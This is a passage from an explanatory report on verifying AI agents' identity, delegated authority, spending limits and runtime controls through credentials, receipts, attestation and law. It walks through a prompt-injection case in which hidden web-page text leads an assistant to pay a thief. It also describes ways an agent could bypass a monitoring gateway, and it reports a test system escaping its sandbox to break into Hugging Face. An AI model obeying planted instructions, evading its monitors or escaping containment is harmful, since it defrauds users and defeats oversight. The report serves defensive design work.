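3. Ana signs a delegation credential, which South and colleagues call a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by their hashes, and so ties the grant to her and to this assistant. It also sets the scope (one plumber, at most £150), an expiry time, and a place to check whether she has withdrawn the grant.
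4. The assistant presents the tokens to the booking site.
5. The site checks the signatures, the references between the tokens, the expiry time and whether Ana has withdrawn the grant. It then compares the request with the scope and refuses a £400 booking.

The last check matters most, and the assistant must not be able to skip it. An instruction to stay under £150 doesn't enforce the limit, because a language model may forget or misread it. South and colleagues make the same point about giving an agent a credit card number and asking it to keep to a budget. They would instead leave the card with the booking service, which can enforce the limit itself.

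The design fails if the assistant can use Ana's signing key, because it could then write itself a larger grant. Ana can reduce this risk by keeping the key in hardware that signs only when she touches it. Attackers may also steal the tokens and use them until they expire. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens.

This approach is weaker on privacy. The booking site learns who Ana is, and her identity provider may learn which sites her agent visits. South and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the agent carries credentials and reveals only the facts each site needs. However, developers would have to rebuild the renewal and withdrawal functions that OpenID software already provides.

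### What standards bodies have done since

In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which requested advice on a possible demonstration project. NIST asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to give it only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. NIST planned to use existing standards, including OAuth and the Model Context Protocol, which is commonly used to connect AI models to tools and now relies on OAuth to authorise agents.

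The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Identiverse). Then, in August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

The project would start with agents inside organisations, where one organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. This is a sensible start, but it leaves out the people who most need the evidence, such as Shambaugh, who had no control over MJ Rathbun, or a plumber, who has none over a repairs company's assistant.

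At the IETF, most proposals for delegation are still individual drafts. One of them, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), deals with requests that pass through several agents. The final recipient may have to rely on the issuer of the latest token to report the earlier steps. The draft adds a signed receipt for each step so that the recipient can check the history itself.

The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working on the narrower problem of verifying which operator runs a bot. Many sites recognise a bot by the name it gives in its requests, which any other program can copy. Under the group's approach, a bot's operator publishes a public key and the bot signs its requests with the matching private key. A site can then tell a genuine bot from an imitation and knows which operator to complain to. The signature doesn't show which of the operator's customers sent the bot, or what that customer allowed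 it to do.

### Delegation receipts

In all these systems, the company running the agent may still have the only record of what its customer asked for. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes that the customer sign a receipt before the agent acts.

1. The repairs company shows Ana the instructions it will give the assistant, together with the proposed permissions, prohibitions and time limit.
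2. Ana reviews them and signs the receipt, which includes a hash of the company's instructions.
3. The company's software sends the receipt to a tamper-evident log.
4. The log adds a trusted timestamp and returns an inclusion proof. The assistant may start only after this arrives.

Before each action, the assistant's software runs up to fourteen checks, including that Ana hasn't revoked the receipt, that the action is on the permitted list, and that the company's instructions still have the same hash as when she signed. If the company tells the assistant to favour expensive partners after Ana has signed, the hashes no longer match and the software must refuse to act. It must also log the refusal, because a series of refused requests may be the first sign that something is wrong.

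This protects Ana against later changes, but not against an instruction already in the text when she signed. She would have to notice it herself, and the text may be several pages long. The company can also keep the text out of the public log and publish only the hash, so Ana should keep her own copy.

The checks run on the agent's side, and Nelson acknowledges that a compromised program could get permission for one thing and then do another. To address this, Nelson proposes special hardware and further blocks in the operating system. The pseudocode in the May 2026 version rejects any receipt that an agent has already presented in the same session. Taken literally, this would limit each receipt to one action per session. In that version, each permission names an operation and a resource, such as "read" and "calendar", but has no standard place for an amount of money, so Ana's £150 limit would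 need an extension.

In *Individual Submission*, a message to the SCITT mailing list, Nelson confirms that the draft has no official standing. Nelson updated the draft in June, and that version expires on 15 December 2026.

### Passing on part of a $500 limit

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. Nelson requires a sub-agent to have fewer permissions than its parent, to hold them for no longer than the parent does, and to inherit all the parent's prohibitions. By default, authority can pass down at most three levels before the user has to sign again. An agent with a single permission therefore can't pass it on, because the sub-agent would have as much authority as its parent.

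A more serious gap is that the rule compares each sub-agent with its parent but not with the other sub-agents. Even if receipts carried amounts, an agent with a $500 limit could give ten sub-agents a $200 limit each, which could together spend $2,000. The four copies of Ana's assistant could overspend in the same way.

*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) solves this by treating authority as money that an agent hands over rather than a document it copies. A signed grant states the limit, and a shared database tracks the balance. The payment software reserves the amount in the database before each purchase and records it as spent afterwards. The balance is the limit minus everything spent or reserved.

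A café owner might let an agent spend $500 on cups and coffee beans until the end of Friday. The agent could then give a sub-agent $200 of that budget to spend only on cups, until the end of Thursday.

| Request, in order | Result | Agent's balance | Sub-agent's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passes $200 to the sub-agent | Accepted | $300 | $200 |
| Sub-agent buys cups for $150 | Accepted | $300 | $50 |
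| Sub-agent orders more cups for $80 | Refused, balance too low | $300 | $50 |
| Sub-agent orders beans for $40 | Refused, cups only | $300 | $50 |
| Agent orders beans for $350 | Refused, balance too low | $300 | $50 |
| Agent orders beans for $250, but the connection drops before the shop confirms | Charged, since the order may have gone through | $50 | $50 |
| Agent passes $100 to another sub-agent | Refused, balance too low | $50 | $50 |
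| Sub-agent orders cups for $50 on Friday | Refused, grant expired | $50 | $50 |

The $350 order would have brought total spending to exactly the $500 the owner had allowed. The database rejects it because $50 of the remaining money now belongs to the sub-agent. The database also charges for the dropped connection as a deliberate precaution. If it had restored the $250 and the order had gone through, the agent could have spent the same money twice.

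A setting in the agent's grant determines whether the owner's withdrawal of that grant also stops the sub-agent or lets it keep the money it has already received. An owner who suspects the agent of giving money to accomplices would want to stop the sub-agent too, but has to choose that option in advance.

The scheme depends on everyone using the same database. Schrock states that two separate databases could each let the agent spend the full $500. A bank or a single company could run a shared database, but shops that keep separate records could not enforce a joint limit. As of August 2026, the only implementation came from Schrock's own team, and it lacked several of the required features.

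### A person behind the agent, but no name

Some services need to know only that one person isn't using many agents to claim extra shares of something, not whom each agent works for. In March 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit, a toolkit for this purpose. According to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*, a person whom World has verified by iris scan can delegate their World ID to an agent, which then carries cryptographic proof that it acts for a unique human. The toolkit works with x402, a payment protocol from Cloudflare and Coinbase that lets sites charge agents small sums.

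A ticket site could use this to limit each person to four tickets, however many agents they send. On Moltbook, where people ran an average of 88 agents each, a vote could count each owner once. The site doesn't learn who the person is, but it also doesn't learn whether they approved a particular purchase or even know what the agent is doing.

| What the agent shows | For whom it acts | What it may do |
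|---|---|---|
| Its owner's password | Looks like the owner in person | Anything the owner can |
| Authenticated delegation | A specific person | Whatever the grant allows, until it expires |
| Proof from AgentKit | A unique but unnamed person | Not shown by the proof |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Not shown, though the operator is | Not shown |

AgentKit has the same limits as other personhood credentials. Shambaugh couldn't have used it to find out who ran MJ Rathbun, and if someone like Ben rents out his credential, the site links the agent to him instead of the person running it.

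### When the authority is valid but the instruction isn't

An attacker can plant instructions in the web pages and messages that an agent reads, a technique known as *prompt injection*. Suppose Ana's assistant visits a plumber's page containing hidden instructions for AI agents to secure the booking by sending a £140 deposit to a thief's account, and the assistant sends the money.

Every check so far would pass. The assistant is the one Ana registered, her signature is genuine, the grant hasn't expired, and £140 is within the limit. Ana authorised the assistant to pay a plumber, but the instruction to pay this account came from the thief. Anyone who looked only at the grant would probably conclude that she had approved the payment. To show otherwise, Ana would need a record of the page the assistant read.

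Nelson tries to block such actions by letting the receipt list trusted sources of instructions, such as the user but not web pages. The software refuses an action if its label names any other source, but skips this check if the action has no label. Even if labels were mandatory, somebody would have to work out the source, and a language model that has been fooled is unreliable at identifying what fooled it. An action may also have more than one source. Ana told the assistant to pay a plumber, and the web page supplied the account number. Honest plumbers' web pages also supply account numbers.

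Nelson also gives each session a trust score, which starts at 100 and falls when the software detects something suspicious. With the default settings in the May version, each detected injection lowers the score by 0.8 points, and the session stops when the score drops below 10, which would take 113 detected injections. A separate risk score can trigger a request for Ana's approval much sooner, but only if the software recognises the attack.

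Tight permissions are more dependable because they don't require anyone to recognise an attack. South and colleagues point out that such permissions still limit what an agent can do after someone has tricked it. If Ana's grant allowed payments only through the booking site, to plumbers already listed there, the transfer to the thief's account would fail. Even without that restriction, she would lose at most £150.

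### Binding authority to a purpose

FAI's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a response to NIST's concept paper, goes further and ties an agent's authority to a purpose its principal has declared. Each agent would also have a real and unique person behind it, whom services would know only by a pseudonym. The software blocks any action that doesn't serve the declared purpose, whoever suggested it, rather than trying to detect planted instructions. FAI reports that this approach showed near-perfect resistance to prompt injection on standard benchmarks.

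The idea is promising for narrow tasks. If Ana's purpose is "book a plumber to fix my boiler", transferring money without a booking or emailing her address book to a stranger doesn't serve it. But paying £140 for a visit to a fraudster with a convincing page for a fake plumbing firm does fit the purpose. A broad purpose such as "deal with my email" rules out very little, since forwarding an invoice to an outside address may be part of the job. Good benchmark results therefore don't guarantee similar protection when the purpose is vague or an attacker can tailor the attack to it.

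Someone also has to turn the purpose into rules that software can apply. Nelson bans ordinary language from the list of permissions because a phrase like "manage email" doesn't specify whether the agent may delete messages. South and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a language model translates the user's words into exact permissions and the user checks the result. In their example, someone lets an agent read and write in the folders for one project but not in any financial folders, and the model lists those folders. The translation should happen before the agent reads anything from outside, because a planted instruction could otherwise influence the rules meant to stop it.

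All of this assumes that people read what they approve. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who get too many requests start granting them without looking. Nelson describes the same problem with permissions. Some users grant too much at the start so that the agent won't get stuck, while others grant too little, get interrupted repeatedly, and widen the permissions out of frustration. Either way, the signed scope becomes a "legal fiction". A dishonest company could also flood a user with requests so that one gets approved unread.

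Nelson proposes a trial run. The agent attempts the task in a sandbox with invented data, while software records every operation it tries. The user then gets a plain-language summary with the risky operations marked, and approves or removes each one. This is much easier than guessing in advance what an agent will need. But the trial may miss something the agent needs only occasionally, and a company that wants broad permissions can build an agent that asks for them during the trial. For companies that see no need for manual review, the draft also offers a "guided mode" that automates every step from trial to approval, including the only one in which a person considers the permissions.

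Approving an agent's permissions without reading them weakens the evidence of consent more than it weakens the limits on the agent. A £150 cap protects Ana even if she never noticed it, so banks and booking sites could set low caps by default and ask her only about unusual or expensive actions. But her signature on a broad grant of authority is weak evidence that she wanted what followed. If the repairs company wrote the scope, set the limit at £1,000 and got Ana's approval in two seconds, the receipt proves only that she tapped a button. The company should have to show more than that before she pays for the £400 visit.

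## Proof of control: evidence that an agent stayed within its limits

Ana's grant shows what she allowed the assistant to do, but not whether it stayed within those limits. Usually only the operator knows, and sometimes even the operator doesn't. In summer 2026, a system using OpenAI's models escaped from a *sandbox*, a closed environment for testing software, during an evaluation of its hacking skills. It then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face found and stopped the break-in, but OpenAI didn't trace it to its own evaluation until five days later, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*.

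OPAQUE, which sells technology for protecting data while computers process it, concluded from the incident that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force (statement quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). Several groups are now trying to produce evidence that can prove this.

### Four meanings of control

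If Ana asks who controls the repairs company's assistant, she could mean any of four things.

- **Holding its keys.** Whoever has the assistant's private key can sign as the assistant. This may be an engineer at the company or a thief.
- **Having authority over it.** The company has a right to instruct the assistant, and so does Ana within her own booking. The thief has no such right.
- **Keeping it within limits.** Something prevents the assistant from spending more than £150.
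- **Being able to stop it.** Someone can halt the assistant in the middle of a task.

A company can have the first two kinds of control over an agent that ignores every limit, so the phrase "proof of control" is ambiguous. LF Decentralized Trust Labs, which hosts early-stage projects, describes one that lets agents prove that a particular person or organisation controls them. This is proof of authority. Patchwork's *Proof of Control*, a page collecting ideas for meetings on AI standards, uses the phrase more loosely, for anything from identity checks to payment receipts. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that academics, AI laboratories and governments now discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Knowing who holds an agent's keys does little to reduce that risk if nobody can limit or stop the agent.

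It is also hard to prove that an agent has stopped. The draft *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), posted with the IETF, separates events that logs often merge. Suppose the company's fraud team orders all four copies of Ana's assistant to stop. One program issues the order, another carries it, and each copy's server then applies it, refuses it or fails to apply it. If only three servers apply the order, a single log entry reading "stopped" is wrong about the fourth copy, which keeps booking plumbers. Even a separate entry for each server doesn't show that the bookings stopped, unless someone checked for new ones.

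| Evidence | Keys | Authority | Limits | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature from the agent's key | Someone could use the key | None | None | None |
| Registry entry | Which key belongs to the agent | The operator, if the registry checks | None | None |
| Delegation credential | None | What the principal granted | States them, but doesn't show that the agent kept to them | Only at services that check for withdrawal |
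| Remote attestation | Whether known software holds the key, if the report covers it | None | Those that the attested software enforces | None |
| Record of a stop order | None | Who gave the order, if signed | None | Yes, if it covers the effect on every copy |

### Proof-of-Control v0.1

The Advanced AI Society, an industry group led by Tricia Wang, adopted "proof of control" as the name of a standard. It chose a panel at Davos in early 2026 to launch the initiative, according to *How Do We Know We Can Trust Agents?*, the invitation from Edge & Node, the blockchain company that sponsored the event.

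*The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026) reports Wang's argument that people can't approve every step once agents make trillions of transactions, so machines will have to check machines. At present, outsiders must either take an AI company's word for what its agents did or rely on an outside evaluator such as METR. Wang would instead require agents to prove that they are authorized to do what they are doing, using distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs. Roberts acknowledges that this may look self-serving, because the group includes several prominent people from the blockchain industry. But its advisers also include the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the technology writer Clay Shirky.

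LF Decentralized Trust's *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026) announced that version 0.1 of a proof-of-control standard would be presented on 23 September. The standard is meant to provide tamper-evident evidence that an agent stayed within its controls, and to tie that evidence to a known operator. Buyers, insurers and regulators should be able to check the evidence without special access. The standard covers six domains: provenance, privacy, portability, authorization, identity and security.

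The announcement doesn't define these domains or give a record format or a test that a product must pass. It shows what the standard is for, but not whether it would work. Judging by their names, identity and authorization presumably cover the questions that registries and delegation credentials address, and provenance the origin of software or data. Portability is harder to read as a limit on an agent. It may refer to the evidence, which the announcement says should mean the same thing to everyone who receives it.

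According to *How Do You Prove an AI Agent Was Authorized to Act?*, by the vendor insumermodel, Proof-of-Control also has three levels of evidence: self-verifiable, independently verifiable and, at the top, cryptographically verifiable. This account predates v0.1, which may define the levels differently. The vendor places its own product at the top level. The product checks whether a digital wallet meets some condition, such as holding a certain token, and returns a signed yes or no. The signature proves only that the vendor gave this answer, so a recipient who can't read the wallet independently still has to trust that the answer is correct.

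Roberts considers the Linux Foundation's hosting of the first version the most notable sign of support. It is hosted as a community lab within LF Decentralized Trust, the foundation's branch for blockchain and digital identity. Labs are for early work, so hosting does not amount to adoption.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Evidence about limits is convincing only if the company can't fake it. One approach is to have the company's computer report which software it is running, using a chip that the company can't make produce a false report. Suppose the assistant can reach its tools only through a *gateway*, a small program that checks each request against the company's rules. The company wants to prove to a plumber that this gateway is running.

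1. The company starts the gateway in a protected area of a server's processor. The processor encrypts the gateway's memory, so the server's other software and the staff of the data centre can't read it.
2. As the gateway loads, the processor hashes the program and the rules packaged with it. The result is the *measurement*. With the toy hash used earlier for logs, a program numbered 45 and rules numbered 58 give 45 × 10 + 58 = 508, which leaves 3 after division by 101. Rules numbered 68 would leave 13.
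3. The gateway creates a pair of keys inside the protected area and gives the processor a hash of the public one.
4. A *verifier*, such as an auditing firm, sends a random number that it has never used before.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the hash of the public key and the random number. It signs with a key held in the chip, which the chip's maker has certified.
6. The verifier checks the maker's certificate, the signature and the random number. It then compares the measurement with the value it expects, which it calculated from a copy of the software that it had reviewed.
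7. The verifier tells the plumber whether the report passed, and the plumber decides whether to rely on it.

In the standard vocabulary, the server is the *attester* and the plumber is the *relying party*. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Hardjono, Fossati and Scarlata, 2026) proposes a common format for the verifier's findings, so that a relying party can apply one policy to machines from different makers.

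The random number stops the company from saving a good report and presenting it again after changing the software. The public key stops the company from forwarding reports from an approved gateway on one server while dealing with customers from another. If the plumber's connection uses the key named in the report, it must end inside the approved gateway. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) covers both problems and how often a machine should attest again. If the server reports every ten minutes, the company could run other software for nine of them, unless the plumber insists on a connection tied to a current report.

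Frequent reports help less against an attacker who exploits a bug in the running gateway, because the measurement in this example covers what the processor loaded, which the exploit doesn't change.

Measuring the gateway is more useful than measuring the language model behind the assistant. The gateway is a short program that compares payments with a limit, so an auditor can read it and work out what it will do. Measuring a model's weights identifies the model exactly but doesn't reveal how it will respond to Ana's next message.

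### TRACE

An attestation report contains little more than a hash of some software, so it provides limited information about agents on its own. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) adds the missing context. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation in Abu Dhabi, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation on 25 August 2026. The Linux Foundation provides neutral governance, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, hosts the technical work.

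A TRACE record is a single signed file. The project's description, *TRACE v0.1* (2026), includes an example for an agent that processes payments and lists the existing standards that TRACE combines.

| Part of the record | Content in the example | Existing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The name of a payments program | SPIFFE |
| Model | Provider, version and a hash of the weights | AIBOM |
| Machine | An AMD processor with protected memory, and the measurement | RATS and EAT |
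| Rules | A hash of the rules, their version and the setting "enforce" | None listed |
| Data | "Confidential" | None listed |
| Tools | A hash of the transcript, and a count of three calls | MCP and A2A |
| Origin of the software | Which system built it, and a hash | SLSA |
| Verifier's finding | "Affirming", with a link to the verifier's policy | EAR |
| Log entry | A link to a public registry | SCITT |

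EAT also supplies the format of the whole file, and RATS defines the roles of attester, verifier and relying party. Signing the measurement and transcript together prevents some obvious substitutions. For example, the company can't attach a good measurement from Monday to Tuesday's transcript.

Only the rules and the class of data have no outside standard, and these matter most for judging whether the agent behaved properly. TRACE gives the company a common way to prove which rules it used, but does not specify what the rules should say or what makes data "confidential".

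The model entry in the example names one of Anthropic's Claude models and gives a hash of its weights. A company that uses such a model over the internet never receives the weights, so it would have to get the hash from the provider. The chip in the company's own server can't confirm that the provider used that model. TRACE's reference implementation puts its protected check where the agent calls its tools. The company can attest that check without having the model.

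Sokolov's draft *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* would tie a signed record of an agent's action, its authority and the outcome to a hardware report, so that a verifier could assess the two together.

TRACE is still a developer preview whose format may change. Poireault reports nearly 135,000 downloads of its library in the first ten weeks. That suggests interest, but automated systems often download the same package many times, so the number of companies using it may be far smaller.

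### A rule against sending customer data outside

Suppose the repairs company forbids its assistant to send customer data outside the company. A program can't apply that instruction directly, so the engineers write a narrower rule that the gateway must block any message to an outside address if it contains a name, street address, phone number or email address from the customer database. In one session, the assistant makes three requests.

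| Request | Gateway's decision |
|---|---|
| Read Ana's file | Allow, because nothing leaves the company |
| Ask a parts supplier for the price of a valve | Allow, because the message contains no customer data |
| Email Ana's phone number to a marketing firm | Block |

The company produces a valid TRACE record, with the text of the rules and the transcript. If the chip's protections held, an auditor can establish that the approved gateway was running, had loaded exactly these rules, and handled these three requests and no others. They can also apply the rules to each request and confirm the decisions. This is much stronger evidence than the company's word, because the company can't add the rule after a complaint or replace the third request with a harmless one.

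The transcript contains Ana's phone number, so giving it to an outside auditor would send customer data outside the company. Sharing only the record, which holds nothing but hashes, would avoid this, but the auditor couldn't check the decisions from hashes alone. The company could instead let the auditor's program read the transcript inside a protected area and release only the result.

Ana could still come to harm in a session with a valid record.

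**The rule may be badly written.** The assistant could spell out Ana's phone number in words, and the gateway wouldn't match them with the digits in the database. Or it could tell a stranger that "the customer with the broken boiler" is away until Friday. That message contains none of the four listed kinds of data, but it might help a burglar who knows the street.

**The assistant may use another channel.** If it also has a web browser that bypasses the gateway, it can reveal Ana's phone number to the owner of an outside page by including the number in the web address it opens. The gateway's record would still list three requests, all handled correctly. Similarly, if OpenAI's test system left its sandbox by a route that no gateway monitored, a gateway's record would have shown nothing unusual.

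An agent may cause harm without breaking its rules. For example, an assistant that is forbidden to send data outside the company could read in Ana's file that she has a newborn baby and no heating, and double her price.

**Obeying the rule may cause the harm.** Ana writes that she smells gas and feels faint, then stops replying. The assistant tries to send her address to the emergency gas service, and the gateway blocks the message.

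Better engineering can reduce the first two risks. The company can list the few outside addresses that the assistant may contact and block the rest, so it doesn't need to recognise every form of a phone number. It can also close every network route except the gateway, and include that setting in the measurement. Even strong evidence that the assistant followed a rule about data doesn't address the last two risks, because they require someone to think about what the company should want from the assistant.

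OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says in Poireault's report that TRACE can prove what agents "actually did". In this example, it proves only what the assistant did through the gateway. *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents* (Gillin, 2026) describes tools with which a buyer and a seller each keep a signed history and compare the two afterwards. The start-up's founder, Steven Mih, is more careful than Fulkerson and concedes that these histories, like any log, may be inaccurate or incomplete. His company's checks against business or legal rules can find that the agent met a requirement, that it missed the requirement, or that nobody could evaluate it. If the assistant had a browser outside the gateway, the honest result for the rule on customer data would be that nobody could evaluate it.

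### Re-running the model or proving the calculation

Attestation requires trust in a chip. Two other methods can show that a particular model produced a particular reply without relying on special hardware.

An auditor can **re-run the computation** with the same model, the same input and the same random choices, then compare the replies. The auditor needs the model's weights, which the leading AI laboratories usually keep secret, and a stored copy of everything the agent read, because web pages and prices change.

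Even honest runs can give different replies, because computers round numbers and chips that split up the work may add them in a different order. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A small difference like this can change which word a language model picks, after which the two replies diverge. The auditor must either make both machines calculate in the same order or accept near matches, which leaves some room for cheating.

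Re-running every session roughly doubles the computation, but re-running a sample may be enough. If the auditor picks 1% of sessions at random, after the company has committed to its records, the computation rises by about 1%. The auditor then has a 1% chance of catching a company that cheats in one session and a 95% chance of catching one that cheats in 300. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a company that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but would probably miss a single disastrous action.

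**Zero-knowledge proofs of inference** (running a trained model) let the company keep its weights secret. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves that they turn a given input into a given reply. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the model's work, because most of it consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and checking such a product takes far less effort than calculating it.

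For example, the company states that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2.
2. It multiplies each row of the second grid by these numbers and adds up the results. This gives 5 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 17 and 7 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 23.
3. It does the same with the first grid, using 17 and 23, and gets 63 and 143.
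4. It does the same with the company's product, using 1 and 2 again, and also gets 63 and 143.

If the company had put 23 in place of 22, the last step would have given 65 instead of 63. An incorrect product can pass by luck, but drawing the random numbers from a large range makes this very unlikely. For grids with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for calculating the product the ordinary way. Full proof systems add cryptography so that the verifier never sees the weights.

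Making the proof is the slow part. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) in under 15 minutes, producing a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Without a proof, a comparable run takes around a second on a powerful chip, so proving it took hundreds of times longer. Researchers have since published faster methods, so the time needed is probably shorter today. But the leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and an agent may run its model hundreds of times in one task.

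| Method | Extra computing | What the checker relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Usually small | The chip's maker and the reviewed software |
| Re-running | As much again for each session checked | Access to the weights, stored inputs and matching arithmetic |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hundreds of times the original run in the 2024 example | The mathematics of the proof system and the program that implements it |

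Neither alternative shows that an agent stayed within its limits. Even a perfect proof that a certain model wrote a message containing Ana's phone number doesn't show whether the message was sent or whether a rule forbade it. To show compliance, it makes more sense to prove the gateway's decision. Comparing a message with a list of customer data takes far less computing than running a language model, so proving the comparison should also take much less computing than proving the model's output. The proof could also hide the message and the list, so the auditor could confirm the decision without seeing Ana's data.

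### Trusting the mechanism

LF Decentralized Trust describes the goal of standards like Proof-of-Control as evidence in which "what you trust is the mechanism itself". Attestation achieves part of this, because the repairs company can no longer lie about the rules it applied unless it defeats the chip, exploits a flaw in the gateway or gets help from the verifier. But the plumber still has to trust the other companies that make the chip, review the software and run the verifier.

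**The chip's maker** certifies the keys that sign the reports. If a maker certified a false key or lost control of its signing keys, any software could look approved. AMD and Intel also helped write TRACE, which relies on their products. Their involvement is reasonable because they know the hardware best, but they have little reason to dwell on its weaknesses.

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail that exploits these weaknesses. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from systems using recent Intel and AMD processors. They could then produce false reports that passed verification. Other teams published related attacks the same year. The chipmakers replied that these protections are not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access.

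That reply is reasonable for a customer who rents a server and worries about hackers elsewhere on the network, but it is less reassuring for proof of control, because the party with physical access may be the one whose conduct is in question. If the repairs company keeps the server in its own office, it has both the opportunity and a reason to attack the chip. If it rents the server from a large cloud provider, it has much less opportunity, and the plumber relies on the provider to guard the building. A careful verifier should want to know where the machine is and who can open it, because the chip's signature doesn't establish either.

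Signatures are another weak point. The key in TRACE's example record uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. After the NSA's advisory of December 2026, Valsorda suspected that this type of curve was broken. If he is right, a forger might not need access to the server.

**The writer of the rules** is often the operator itself. The repairs company could load a rule that allows every request, and the gateway would enforce it. The record would still contain a correct measurement, a genuine hash of the rules and the setting "enforce", so a verifier that assessed only the machine would approve it. Someone who sees only the record can't tell from the hash whether the rule is strict or allows everything.

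The plumber therefore needs to know which rules the hash stands for. The company could publish its rules, but that would also show an attacker where the gaps are. Alternatively, a trade association or insurer could review a standard set of rules and publish its hash, which the plumber's software would compare with the one in the record. The plumber and Ana wouldn't have to read the rules themselves, but they would depend on the reviewer having read them properly. An insurer that has to pay when a customer's data leaks would have a good reason to read them properly.

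## Legal duties to register, keep logs and answer for agents

Unless a law or a business partner requires it, a repairs company has little reason to collect evidence that could help a customer sue. Laws can require whoever runs an agent to register it, keep records of what it does, and bear responsibility for the harm it causes. These duties are separate, so a company can meet one and neglect the others. Ana's repairs company might register its assistant and keep a flawless log, then refuse to refund her because it blames her for the overcharge. It might also owe her the money even if it never registered the assistant.

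### Registration in Estonia and China

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan to give AI agents official identity codes. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), people, companies and other organisations could give an agent limited powers, such as permission only to view data or to act within a spending limit. In *Built for Delegation*, a personal commentary, Ilves (2026) argues that the plan extends the system through which Estonians already authorise others to act for them, and gives agents no new rights or legal personality. He was replying to a Bloomberg headline that described the plan as granting legal rights to bots.

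The bill that followed is much narrower. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that it would at first let each individual register one agent and would leave out companies. A shared register would link the agent's code to the person, so that authorities could check whom the agent is acting for. Registration would be optional. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill, which amends the Public Information Act, on 12 November. It has no legal force until parliament passes it.

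Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent the government eleven pages of criticism, calling the draft incomplete and contradictory and warning that adopting it unchanged could be dangerous. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline for comments. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), one of the code's stated purposes is to ensure that agents act safely and under control. Cybernetica's Arne Ansper objected that registration alone can't make an agent secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign that is about as secure as an Estonian ID card. Without these, someone who hijacked the agent could use all the authority its owner had given it.

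The limit of one agent per person also requires a rule about what counts as one agent. Ana might use one assistant for repairs and another for email, and the repairs assistant may split into four copies. The repairs company, which is more likely than Ana to face a claim, couldn't register an agent at all in the first phase.

RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate Estonian programme to work out how public offices that receive agents' requests can check whom an agent represents and what it may do. The €1 million programme runs until April 2028 and treats reading information, taking an action and signing separately. Permission to fetch Ana's tax records wouldn't allow an agent to file a return for her, and the return might still need her own signature.

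China is also working on a national identity system for agents, the traceability scheme that He and colleagues are helping to build. A separate national standard for agent interconnection is meant to let agents from different developers identify and work with one another. Neither creates a legal duty to register by itself. Under China's Standardization Law, companies must follow only the standards that the state designates as mandatory, and the rest are recommendations unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them.

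However, Chinese law already sets substantial requirements for the accounts that agents use. The Cybersecurity Law requires many online services, including publishing and messaging services, to collect their users' real identities. It also requires network operators to help the police and state security agencies. If an agent posts a libel through such an account, the authorities can probably trace the account holder even if the agent has no identifier of its own. The victim cannot directly access these identity records, and the account holder may be someone like Ben, who rented out his credential.

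### Records under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules on logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery and lifts, and AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and policing. The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, while one that books plumbers or writes blog posts normally would not.

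The *provider* in the table is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it, such as an employer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
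| 19 | Provider | Keeping the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assigning competent people to oversee the system, and keeping the logs under its own control for at least six months |

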